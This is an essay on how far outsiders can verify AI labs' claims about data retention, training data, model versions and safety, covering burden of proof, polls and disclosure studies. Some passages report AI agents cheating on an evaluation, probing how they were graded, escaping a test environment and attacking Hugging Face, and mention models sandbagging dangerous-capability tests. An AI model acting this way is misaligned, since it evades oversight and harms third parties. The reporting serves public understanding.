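# Trust in AI labs and the checking of what they say about their own software

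## What AI labs ask others to take on trust

An AI lab is a company that trains and sells large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which was part of SpaceX in 2026. Customers type private messages into the labs' products, connect them to company files and let them write and run software. The labs tell customers, regulators and investors about these products, including where the files go, what material the models were trained on and how the models did in tests. Customers can confirm some of this themselves, but much of the rest concerns computers and records that only the lab can see.

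### Four kinds of claim

A claim is a true or false statement by a lab about its own product or conduct. Most claims are about one of four things.

Some of these claims concern user data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible business customers that the company does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. The company also says that its staff cannot review this content and that it does not train models on it unless the customer opts in. A footnote makes an exception for images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review and reporting.

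Some of the claims that AI labs ask others to take on trust concern training data, the material from which a model learned. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists "publicly available knowledge on the Internet" and data from partnerships with other companies among the sources. This description is too broad for a novelist to tell whether her books were included.

Outsiders also rely on labs to say what they have released and whether it has changed. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to its models, offers dated versions such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. A business that builds on a dated version relies on OpenAI to run exactly that version. Labs also change the software around a model, often without an announcement that customers would notice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside checks on the leading labs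 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and warn that an accurate assessment can become misleading "within days or weeks".

The last kind of claim concerns how capable or safe a product is. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's programming tool Codex as "designed to produce high-quality, reliable software changes while operating safely". A claim about what a product is "designed to" do is hard to disprove. Labs make more specific claims in system cards, the documents they publish with models to report tests and known risks. Even then, readers seldom learn the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad results, a problem that Brundage and colleagues note in public information generally.

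### One request, from the user's disk to the lab's storage

How much an outsider can see depends on the part of the system in question. Codex is a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to read, write and run code on a user's machine. Like most such products, it has a client, which runs on the user's machine, and a server, which runs on the lab's own computers. The user can inspect the client but not the server.

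Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that describes the project to newcomers. Bolin, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, traces a request like this through the system. The client first assembles a package of text: standing instructions for the model, a list of tools it may use, the folders it may write to, the name of the current folder and the developer's request. It sends this package, but not yet the README, to OpenAI's server.

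The server arranges the package into a prompt, adds a system message (the highest-priority instructions, which the server words) and runs the model. The model cannot open a file on the developer's disk, so it returns a request to run a command that prints the README. The client runs the command and sends the output to the server along with everything it sent before, so the file's contents leave the developer's machine in this second request. The loop continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the model produces a closing message, and the client normally resends the conversation so far at each step. Codex works this way partly so that OpenAI doesn't have to store the conversation between steps for customers whose terms rule out storage.

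The developer can check a fair amount of this. OpenAI publishes the client's source code, so anyone can read how it builds the package and which instructions it includes. Once the package reaches the server, the developer has only OpenAI's account of which model ran, what the system message contained, what the server wrote to disk and who later opened it. A smaller gap exists in the client, where part of the model's intermediate reasoning arrives as an encrypted block. The client sends this block back, and OpenAI decrypts it on its server.

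OpenAI says it keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. It says these logs may contain prompts and responses. The service that Codex uses also stores the response for at least 30 days as "application state", meaning data that a feature needs to work, unless the request turns this off. The text of the README may therefore be stored in more than one place, under different rules.

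According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the client for Claude Code, its coding agent, saves a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's own disk and by default deletes it after 30 days. The standard retention period for business data on Anthropic's servers is also 30 days. Users can open the local folder on the thirty-first day to see whether the transcript is gone, but they have no similar way to check the servers.

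The training data, internal test results and weights (the numbers that make up a model) never pass through the client. They stay with the lab, except where it chooses to publish a model's weights. Labs can keep these things secret in good faith. Brundage and colleagues note that labs withhold some details of their work on chemical and biological weapons risks because publication could help people get round the safeguards. They also expect outsiders to see less over time, in part because labs may use some dangerous systems only internally, where nobody else can test them.

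### Sending, retention and training

Three things can happen to the README, and a promise about one doesn't cover the other two. The client can send it to the lab, the lab can retain it (keep it after answering the request), and the lab can train a model on it (use the text to adjust the weights of a future model).

Sending is close to unavoidable. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents by a company that sells monitoring tools for AI, observes that none of them is truly local, since the model runs on a remote server and can work only on what reaches it. The differences lie in how much more than the task requires the client sends, and in what the lab does afterwards. Anthropic's terms for Claude Code separate the three fairly cleanly:

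| Account and setting | Sending | Retention by Anthropic | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, model improvement on | Yes | 5 years | Yes |
| Consumer, model improvement off | Yes | 30 days | No |
| Business, standard | Yes | 30 days | Only if the customer opts in |
| Business, zero data retention | Yes | None after the response, with exceptions for law and misuse | Only if the customer opts in |

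Zero data retention, in the bottom row, is an arrangement under which a lab agrees not to store a customer's content after responding to it. The name can mislead, because the lab still receives the content and can store it in some cases. For example, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if it is flagged for breaking the usage rules.

Users can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a setting about training controls whether their data is sent to the company. In July 2026, xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, copied whole code repositories to the company's storage, and switching off "Improve the model" did not stop the copying.

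A lab's data retention can change while its training rules stay the same, as happened at OpenAI in 2025. In a lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other plaintiffs, a court ordered the company to preserve consumer ChatGPT and API content, including deleted chats that it would normally have erased within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order did not change its training rules. It also did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their data. The company's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but a month later it still held some data from April to September of that year.

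### How a statement can fail

People who discover that a lab's statement was wrong tend to call it a lie. On the traditional philosophical definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when she tells someone something she believes to be false, intending that they believe it. By this definition, a spokeswoman who wrongly says that a tool uploads only the files it needs is not lying if she believes it, but she is lying if she knows that the tool uploads everything.

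If a lab's spokeswoman repeats in good faith what the engineers told her, and the engineers had forgotten about an old logging routine, she has made an honest error, but the customer's files have still left the customer's systems. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, thinks the difference between honest error and deception matters a great deal. A passer-by who gives wrong directions by mistake is irritating, whereas a deceiver means to mislead, and that intention damages trust and later dealings.

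A true statement can also mislead. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. This is called paltering. The equivalent for a lab would be to answer the question "Do you keep my code?" with "We do not train on your code." Some philosophers would count such cases as lies, but the traditional definition excludes them, as it does silence. American consumer law does not depend on how lying is defined. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, treats any "representation, omission or practice" that is likely to mislead the consumer as potentially deceptive, and its examples include failure to perform promised services.

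A promise can be sincere when a lab makes it and still fail later. OpenAI's promise to delete erased chats within 30 days is a borderline case. OpenAI did not delete the chats covered by the court order, but its policy had an exception for retention required by law, so on a strict reading the company kept its word. A user who had noticed only the 30-day figure would still have expected those chats to be deleted.

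By contrast, Anthropic changed the rules for its most capable models without an evident breach. From June 2026 it required at least 30 days' data retention for those models, so customers with zero data retention could not use them. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that by September 2, after businesses objected, the company was backing away from the rule and offering a new safeguards system that would eventually give the same privacy protection. Later wording in Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still makes such models unavailable under zero data retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorized it. Older models remained available throughout. Customers who expected the old terms to cover every future model assumed more than those terms offered, but anyone relying on a data policy needs to know its date.

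Outsiders can't at first tell a lie from an honest error, because in both cases they see a statement that conflicts with a fact. Network records may be enough to show that the statement was false, but showing that it was a lie requires evidence of what people inside the company knew. A corporate statement may have passed through engineers, lawyers and marketing staff who each believed their own part of it.

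### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, so a customer can trust an untrustworthy lab or fail to trust a trustworthy one. People also usually trust someone to do a particular thing. O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, says that she might trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone can consistently trust a lab to guard files against thieves but not to report its own bad test results. A survey question about whether people "trust AI companies" combines these separate judgements.

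For O'Neill, judging trustworthiness means asking whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant matter. The failures above correspond roughly to these qualities. An honest error counts against a lab's competence, a lie or a palter against its honesty, and a broken promise against its reliability. So repeated honest errors are still a reason not to depend on a lab.

More trust is not good in itself. O'Neill calls it "a stupid aim" and gives the example of the people who were ruined because they trusted Bernard Madoff, the American financier who stole their savings. A reassuring announcement may make a lab's users more trusting, but it changes nothing on the server and leaves them no safer. Blanket distrust also does harm, since it deprives people of a useful product from a company that may be treating their data exactly as it says. O'Neill prefers to aim for "intelligently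 placed and intelligently refused trust", which requires evidence that people can use.

People do not need trust where they have proof, as O'Neill argued in her 2002 lectures. A developer who has read the Codex client's code and built the program from it does not need to trust OpenAI about what the client does, though she still trusts it about the server. A company that cannot offer proof can still offer evidence by making itself vulnerable to harm if it misbehaves. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions, which makes it vulnerable to her. A lab that publishes its client's source code does something comparable, since anyone who finds an undisclosed upload in the code can make it public, but this covers only the client.

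### Disclosure, verification and audit

Disclosure is information that a lab publishes about itself, by choice or because the law requires it, such as system cards, privacy policies and tables of retention periods. O'Neill doubts that publishing more will help by itself. She argues that openness destroys secrecy but does not necessarily reduce deception, and that large amounts of information that readers cannot assess may only add to their uncertainty. She thinks people place trust well when they can trace a particular statement to its source and check it in some way.

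Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. The evidence has to be outside the claimant's control, since a lab that confirms its own statement from its own records has only added another claim that needs checking. The user who opens the transcript folder on the thirty-first day is verifying Anthropic's claim about local deletion.

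An audit is verification by an outside body that receives non-public information and reports a finding. A firm auditing the 30-day period on Anthropic's servers would need access to the storage systems and their logs, and would then have to report what it found to people without that access. Certification is narrower. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, adopts a definition in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria fixed beforehand. A system can meet all the criteria even if a claim they don't cover is false.

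An audit still requires trust, because readers of the firm's report cannot see the logs themselves and must rely on the auditor's competence and honesty. O'Neill makes this point about auditors, examiners and police, and doubts that the question of who guards the guardians has a complete answer.

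## Who should have to prove what

Checking a claim takes time and money, and often needs access that only the lab can grant. Somebody has to decide who must produce the evidence and who wins if nobody does. Lawyers call this rule the burden of proof. If the burden is on the lab, a claim is rejected unless the lab supports it, whereas if the burden is on the lab's critics, the claim stands until they show it to be false.

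### The case for putting the burden on labs

A lab has records that outsiders can't see, the people who built the model, and the computers to test it on. Outside evaluators usually have less money, fewer staff and less access. If they have to find the danger, and everyone treats the model as safe when they find none, a weak or rushed test helps the lab. If the lab has to show that the model is safe, it loses a permit or a customer when its evidence is thin.

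People who argue this way often point to medicines. An American drug company must run trials, report the risks and wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review the results before it can sell a pill, rather than selling it until someone shows that it harms patients. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung and colleagues that the AI Now Institute quotes, lists air travel, power generation and banking as other industries where firms commonly need permission first.

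AI Now, a research group, wrote the "Zero Trust AI Governance Framework" with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC. In a passage that NTIA quoted in 2024, the three groups said companies "should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". They did not want to rely on companies' good will or leave underfunded agencies and injured users to prove harm afterwards.

This side gained new evidence in the summer of 2026. In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during that test. In separate tests, Anthropic's models hacked three companies, and Anthropic said it had been running them without the safety monitoring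 it uses on public versions.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, concluded from these incidents that "we can't trust [the labs] completely to tell us about the safety of models," as he told reporters in September (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He worries that the evaluations labs publish before a release may not reflect the conditions in which they have run the model. This is not an accusation of lying, because a system card can accurately describe a model with its safeguards on and still tell readers little about the same model with them off. Chan is not a hostile outsider either, as he had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

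Some critics in the AI safety community think outsiders give labs the benefit of the doubt largely because they know and like the people who work there. In their view, labs should earn good faith by making sacrifices, such as giving up any right to approve an outside evaluator's report, and should get very little credit for essays about responsibility.

### "Guilty until proven innocent"

The main objection comes from free-market critics of regulation. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, a study for the Washington think tank R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) complains that precautionary rules treat AI products as "guilty until proven innocent". *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) traces this idea to the precautionary principle. Under its classic wording, from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment,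 even before science has fully established cause and effect. Thierer prefers "permissionless innovation", under which developers would generally be free to release new products and the law would respond to harm through product recalls, consumer protection and the courts.

The critics are right that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe, because tests cover a finite number of requests and users will send others. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the argument that a model's creator can't rule out harmful uses any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator could.

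Success at one task is also a poor predictor of success at another. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. It adds that models can often detect when they are being tested, and that researchers have got models to deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. A law that literally required proof of harmlessness would therefore ban every model.

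Waiting to release a model has drawbacks too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a leading model could do more damage than holding back a drug, because so many people would have used it, for instance to read medical scans or find security flaws in software. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients an unreleased model would have helped.

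The burden of proof can also affect competition, because a large lab can pay lawyers and survive a six-month delay that would put a start-up out of business. Engine, which represents start-ups, told NTIA that mandatory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. OpenAI, one of those companies, told NTIA that it supported licensing for the most capable future models.

Thierer draws a similar lesson from American broadcasting. In the 1950s, the regulator's rules on television licences kept DuMont from growing into a national network, and viewers waited about 30 years for Fox to become the fourth network. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, by contrast, needed nobody's approval to sell computers and software. The history shows that licensing can protect incumbents, but the broadcasting regulators were allocating frequencies and favouring local stations, not testing safety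 or checking whether a company's statements were true.

Most of what labs say about their products is probably accurate. If a business treated every line of OpenAI's documentation as false until its own engineers had confirmed it, installing the software would take too long to be practical.

The point about impossibility defeats the Zero Trust wording, read literally, but it is much weaker against the drug analogy, because the FDA does not ask for proof that a drug is harmless. Carpenter (2024) describes approval regulation as combining minimum experiments with a government licence that depends at least partly on them. A developer can meet such requirements. Konrad and colleagues propose something similar for AI in fields such as medicine and credit, with approval for a particular use rather than for a model in general. They compare it to authorising a surgeon. Nobody needs a theory of how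 her mind works, but she has to pass examinations, others monitor her results, and someone can withdraw her permission to operate. Under their scheme, a system with excellent test results would still fail if, for example, nobody had the power to withdraw it.

The analogy with drug approval has weaknesses. Carpenter doubts that regulators could easily define the product, and notes the deep uncertainty about AI's harms. A lab can also give a model new instructions or tools the day after approval, whereas a pill's formula stays the same. Even drug regulators don't always monitor products closely after approving them. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of documents for FDA-approved AI medical devices contained a forward-looking study of how the device performed once on the market.

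MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's attacks happened during testing, before the public could use the models, so a licence to sell the models would have come too late to prevent the attacks.

### Conviction, licensing and reliance

"Guilty until proven innocent" is a phrase about criminal trials, but people also apply it to licensing and ordinary caution. These three situations call for different amounts of evidence.

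In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a wrongful conviction is a grave harm and partly because an innocent person often can't prove that she didn't do something. This standard is appropriate when a prosecutor accuses an executive of fraud. It would also apply to prosecutions under a September 2026 bill that, according to R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), allows prison terms of up to 20 years.

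A licensing rule makes a developer wait until it has met certain conditions, but it doesn't find the developer guilty of anything. The wait burdens both the developer and everyone who would have used the product in the meantime. This delay is easiest to justify where a false claim could do severe, irreversible harm to people who never accepted the risk. By October 2026, the US government was already running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, under a framework it had not published.

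A customer can decline to rely on a lab's claim without doing the lab an injustice. A bank can ask a man for his accounts before lending him money, even if he has never been convicted of fraud. Likewise, a hospital can refuse to send patient records to a lab until it sees evidence that the lab deletes them. The hospital need not think the lab is lying, and the presumption of innocence doesn't entitle the lab to the hospital's business.

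This standard suits most claims about user data. The hospital knows how sensitive its records are and can withhold them if the evidence is poor. A single consumer has far less bargaining power, so she depends more on regulators such as the FTC to act when a company breaks a promise. Licensing would work poorly because labs change their products too often for a regulator to approve each new version of a privacy setting.

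It also suits claims about which model a customer is getting. A business that relies on a model version with a fixed date can rerun its own tests whenever it likes, and would learn little from a licence that a regulator granted months earlier.

Training data is a harder case, because the person with the most at stake may not be a customer. A novelist who suspects that a lab trained a model on her books can't protect herself by refusing to buy the product. Her remedy is a civil lawsuit, where she generally has to show only that her account is more likely true than not. That is a lighter burden than a prosecutor's, but the lab holds the records that would settle the matter.

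For claims about capability and safety, the burden of proof should depend largely on who would be harmed if the claim were wrong. If a coding agent writes bad code, the customer who relied on it bears most of the loss, but she can limit the risk by trying it on a small project first. Hugging Face had no such chance to limit its risk from OpenAI's test. The case for requiring evidence in advance is strongest when the people at risk can't protect themselves in this way, and by MacCarthy and Beier's argument, the requirement has to cover experiments inside the lab as well as sales.

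### When a check is worth its cost

A customer deciding whether to rely on a claim can compare the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false, *d* the chance that the check reveals a false claim, *L* the loss from relying on a false claim and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the customer's expected loss is *pL*. With one, she pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the claim is false and the check misses it, so her expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is therefore cheaper whenever

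*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a software company wants to use a coding agent on its private code, and the lab promises to delete the code after each request. The company thinks there is a 2% chance that the promise is false, in which case it would lose $500,000. For $4,000 it can buy a check that catches a false promise nine times out of ten. On average, the check would save the company 0.02 × 0.9 × $500,000, or $9,000, which is $5,000 more than it costs.

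The company buys the check even though it is 98% confident in the lab's promise. The check would stop being worthwhile only if the company put the chance of a false promise below about 0.9%. Checking can therefore be worth the money even when most claims are true.

For a hobbyist whose code is worth $2,000, the same check is worth $36. Paying $4,000 for it would not make sense, but she might reasonably spend a few minutes reading the privacy settings.

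The quality of the check matters as much as the stakes. If the software company's consultant can inspect the client but not the server where the deletion is supposed to happen, *d* might drop from 0.9 to 0.3. The check would then be worth $3,000, which is less than it costs. If *d* is zero, the check isn't worth paying for, however large the possible loss.

The company can also decide not to use the agent. If the agent would save it $8,000, using it unchecked isn't worthwhile, because the expected loss of $10,000 exceeds the savings. With the stronger check, the company has a 98.2% chance of going ahead and collecting the savings, which are worth $7,856 on average. After an expected loss of $1,000 from false promises the check misses and $4,000 for the check itself, the company is $2,856 ahead on average. An honest lab can therefore gain a customer by making its claims easier to check.

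A check can be worth its price to customers as a group even if it isn't to any one of them. Suppose 1,000 small firms would each lose $20,000 if the same promise were false. The check is worth $360 to each firm, so none will pay $4,000 for it, but it is worth $360,000 to all of them together. If one check can serve everybody, somebody should carry it out and publish the result, which is part of the argument for outside audits and public regulators.

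A lab that expects to be checked also has a reason to take more care, which lowers *p* even for customers who never check anything. A customer who counts only her own losses will check too little if a false claim would mainly hurt others, as when a clinic gives a lab its patients' records.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. Nobody publishes a reliable count of how often labs' claims turn out false, so the 2% above is an assumption. If the possible loss is as large as human extinction, even a tiny *p* can seem to justify almost any expense. Estimates of that risk vary widely. MacCarthy and Beier quote Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic who works on making models behave as intended, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Others think the labs have largely invented the danger.

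### The charge that labs exaggerate danger

Uljan Sharka runs Domyn, a European AI company worth about $2 billion that the EU chose to build an open-source model. In September 2026 Sharka accused OpenAI and Anthropic of deliberately lying about safety. "This is a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation," Sharka told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*. Sharka claims that AI progress has plateaued, and that the labs train models to behave frighteningly and then pass them off as autonomous. According to Sharka, the talk of doom raises the companies' valuations before they sell shares to the public, and gives them time to build AI that lives up to the hype.

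A lab's warning that its product is dangerous can be false, like any other claim. It may also serve as advertising, since a model that could threaten the world must be powerful. But an accusation of lying needs evidence too, and Sharka offered little beyond years of experience building AI systems and a description of them as "digital books" that do what users tell them. The accusation rests heavily on the labs' motive to exaggerate, which is a good reason to check their statements but cannot show that the statements are false. Sharka also has a motive to exaggerate, since Domyn competes with both companies.

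The labs' reply was not much better. Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that their fears come from private testing and from models Sharka has never seen. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

The attack on Hugging Face is more useful evidence, because the victim disclosed it and METR, a non-profit outside evaluator, investigated it. MacCarthy and Beier describe agents that searched online for answers, tried to work out how the researchers were grading them, and kept trying to break out of confinement until they succeeded. This behavior fits poorly with a plateau, or with the idea that AI is like a book that does what its reader says. Some details remain uncertain because investigators reviewed the agents' records with AI tools that Chan called "super, super unreliable".

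The attack still does not settle how likely extinction is. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Someone else could accept the same facts and see mainly a badly secured experiment. MacCarthy and Beier themselves say better controls might have contained the models.

Some evidence also suggests that the people giving the warnings believe them. Jacob Coxon left a research job at Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed. Court records from a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, include private emails from 2015. In them, Altman told Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, and that Google's leaders did not have "do the right thing" on their side. Altman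 was seeking the support of Musk, who was already worried about the subject, so the emails may partly reflect what Musk wanted to hear. Still, they predate the supposed share-selling scheme by about a decade. This evidence makes a coordinated lie less likely, though the people giving the warnings could be sincere and still be badly wrong.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that debate over whether AI will bring apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and military uses of AI while technology executives grow rich. A warning could have this effect even if the executive who gave it believed every word. Testing Lennard's complaint would therefore require looking at what the public and lawmakers neglect, and the private beliefs of executives would hardly matter.

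### How far the public trusts the labs

Americans mostly distrust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, asked how much trust people had in "the leaders of AI companies". 3% said a lot, 21% said some, 29% said not so much and 45% said none at all. The poll followed weeks of news about rogue agents, which may have lowered trust.

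But distrust was common before those incidents. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers in 2024, but by 2026 the share was 53% among Republicans and those leaning Republican, and 65% among Democrats and those leaning Democratic.

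Other polls ask slightly different questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust "businesses" a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among people under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Respondents might be thinking of their bank or employer rather than OpenAI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four people said technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm.

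None of these questions is about whether people believe a particular claim, such as a promise to delete files. Pew comes closest to the subject of user data. In its survey, 71% expected greater use of AI to make their personal information less secure, yet about half of the adults surveyed used chatbots. People evidently use products from companies they distrust, perhaps because they find them useful or think little is at stake in what they type. All of these polls sampled the general public, so they do not show what software developers think.

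The polls also suggest what might reassure people, though people who support a safeguard might not be reassured by it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a nationally representative Gallup survey that asked who should test AI systems before release. In that survey, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government, and 37% each company testing its own systems. Pew also found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, which may help explain why more people chose experts than the government.

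## What published disclosures let a reader check

Few people can send their own experts into an AI lab, so most have to start with what the lab has published. How much they can check depends on the kind of document and on whether they can try the product themselves.

### What labs publish and how readers can use it

The longest document is usually the system card, which some labs call a model card. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns these documents into trading cards, indexes 28 of them from nine labs and lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Readers can compare a card with those for the lab's earlier models and might ask, for example, why it leaves out a test that the lab reported for the previous three. Readers can repeat a test only if the lab has published the questions and lets them use the model.

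In a risk report, a lab makes a broader argument about how dangerous its models are and why its precautions are enough. Readers can judge whether the conclusion follows from the facts in the report, but they can't tell which facts the lab left out. METR had access to internal data when it concluded that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how much the company's progress had sped up.

Benchmark tables look easier to check, because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone with the model can run again if they know the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) treats two settings as the bare minimum: the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary at random, and the maximum length of an answer. For agents it adds the test plan, the limits on each run and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools. Even with the right settings,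 customers can rerun a benchmark only on the version available to them, which may not be the version the lab tested. Meta, for example, has published a leaderboard score from a version it had not released.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what the lab claims, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose a lab says its model can diagnose patients and cites a high score on a multiple-choice medical exam. The exam tested whether the model could pick the right answer from a list. Real patients don't supply a list of answers, and they forget to mention symptoms, so the lab would need further evidence to support its claim.

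Readers can test almost nothing in a privacy policy, because its promises mostly concern the lab's servers, which they can't inspect. But a customer who saves a copy can later show what the lab promised and when, and a regulator such as the FTC can hold the lab to it.

### How many claims a reader can check

In *From Claim to Check*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-field rubric for whether a reader could reproduce it using only what the developer had released alongside it. Only about 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable.

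The failures had three main causes. Some claims were too ambiguous to test. For example, no particular result would contradict a claim that a model is "safer than ever". Others came with an incomplete description of the test. A score of 80% means something different if the model had ten attempts at each question instead of one. In the remaining cases, outsiders lacked access to something the test depended on, such as a private set of questions.

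Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept. It covers only 61 claims, so a different selection could easily have produced a figure ten points higher or lower. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. The study does show that a customer who believed only what she could confirm from the documents would have to set aside most of what she read.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a less strict standard. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, and found 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated, and the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with only 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Many of the Hugging Face cards come from small developers, so these figures don't measure how the leading labs perform, but they agree in direction with Chaudhury's.

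### Whether the results support the conclusion

A lab can report a test accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A critical review that circulated among AI safety researchers in 2025 argued that this was the usual problem in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the review, the labs published results from tests for dangerous abilities and concluded that their models were safe enough to release, but mostly didn't explain how the results led to that conclusion.

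OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would have put them over its threshold for high risk. It published its model o3's results on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, the point at which a test can no longer tell strong models apart. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not crossed the threshold, although most readers would take these results as a sign that it had. According to the review, OpenAI gave neither its reasoning nor the result that would have changed its mind.

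Readers could only guess at OpenAI's reason, so they could not assess it. It may have been a good one, perhaps that answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

The reviewer also argued that labs underestimated their models' abilities by testing them badly. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, one score rose from 5% to 100%. The reviewer admitted to picking striking examples and did not think Meta's model was dangerous, but argued that Meta could not have known this from such weak tests.

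Later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to argue that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, but that safeguards made the models acceptable anyway. The safeguards were mainly filters that block dangerous answers and security to prevent theft of the weights. This dealt with the complaint about o3, but readers now had to assess the safeguards. The same reviewer thought Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that their filters were hard to get round, while Google DeepMind published almost none. xAI reported that its model answered at most 1% of harmful requests, yet the reviewer found that it did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas. The labs' security claims were even harder to assess, partly because describing a lab's defences in detail would also help thieves.

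### Transparency scores

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored AI developers out of 100 on how much they publish about such things as their training data, the model itself and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any year, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

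The fall in the average score overstates how much companies cut back on what they publish. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several criteria stricter, added new ones and scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. None of these four got more than 32. The average would have been about 49 without them, and even with them it was about four points above the 2023 level.

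The share of companies that agreed to submit a report about themselves when the researchers contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, another sign of decline that doesn't depend on the scoring. Training data remained one of the areas where companies disclosed the least. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for describing the model itself, which includes basic facts such as its size.

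A high score shows that a company published a lot, but not that what it published is true. A company could in principle gain points by publishing falsehoods that nobody can detect.

### Why silence does not expose a weak lab

Someone who knew only the economic theory of disclosure would not expect the gap between 14 and 95. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a seller can't gain by hiding bad news, because buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

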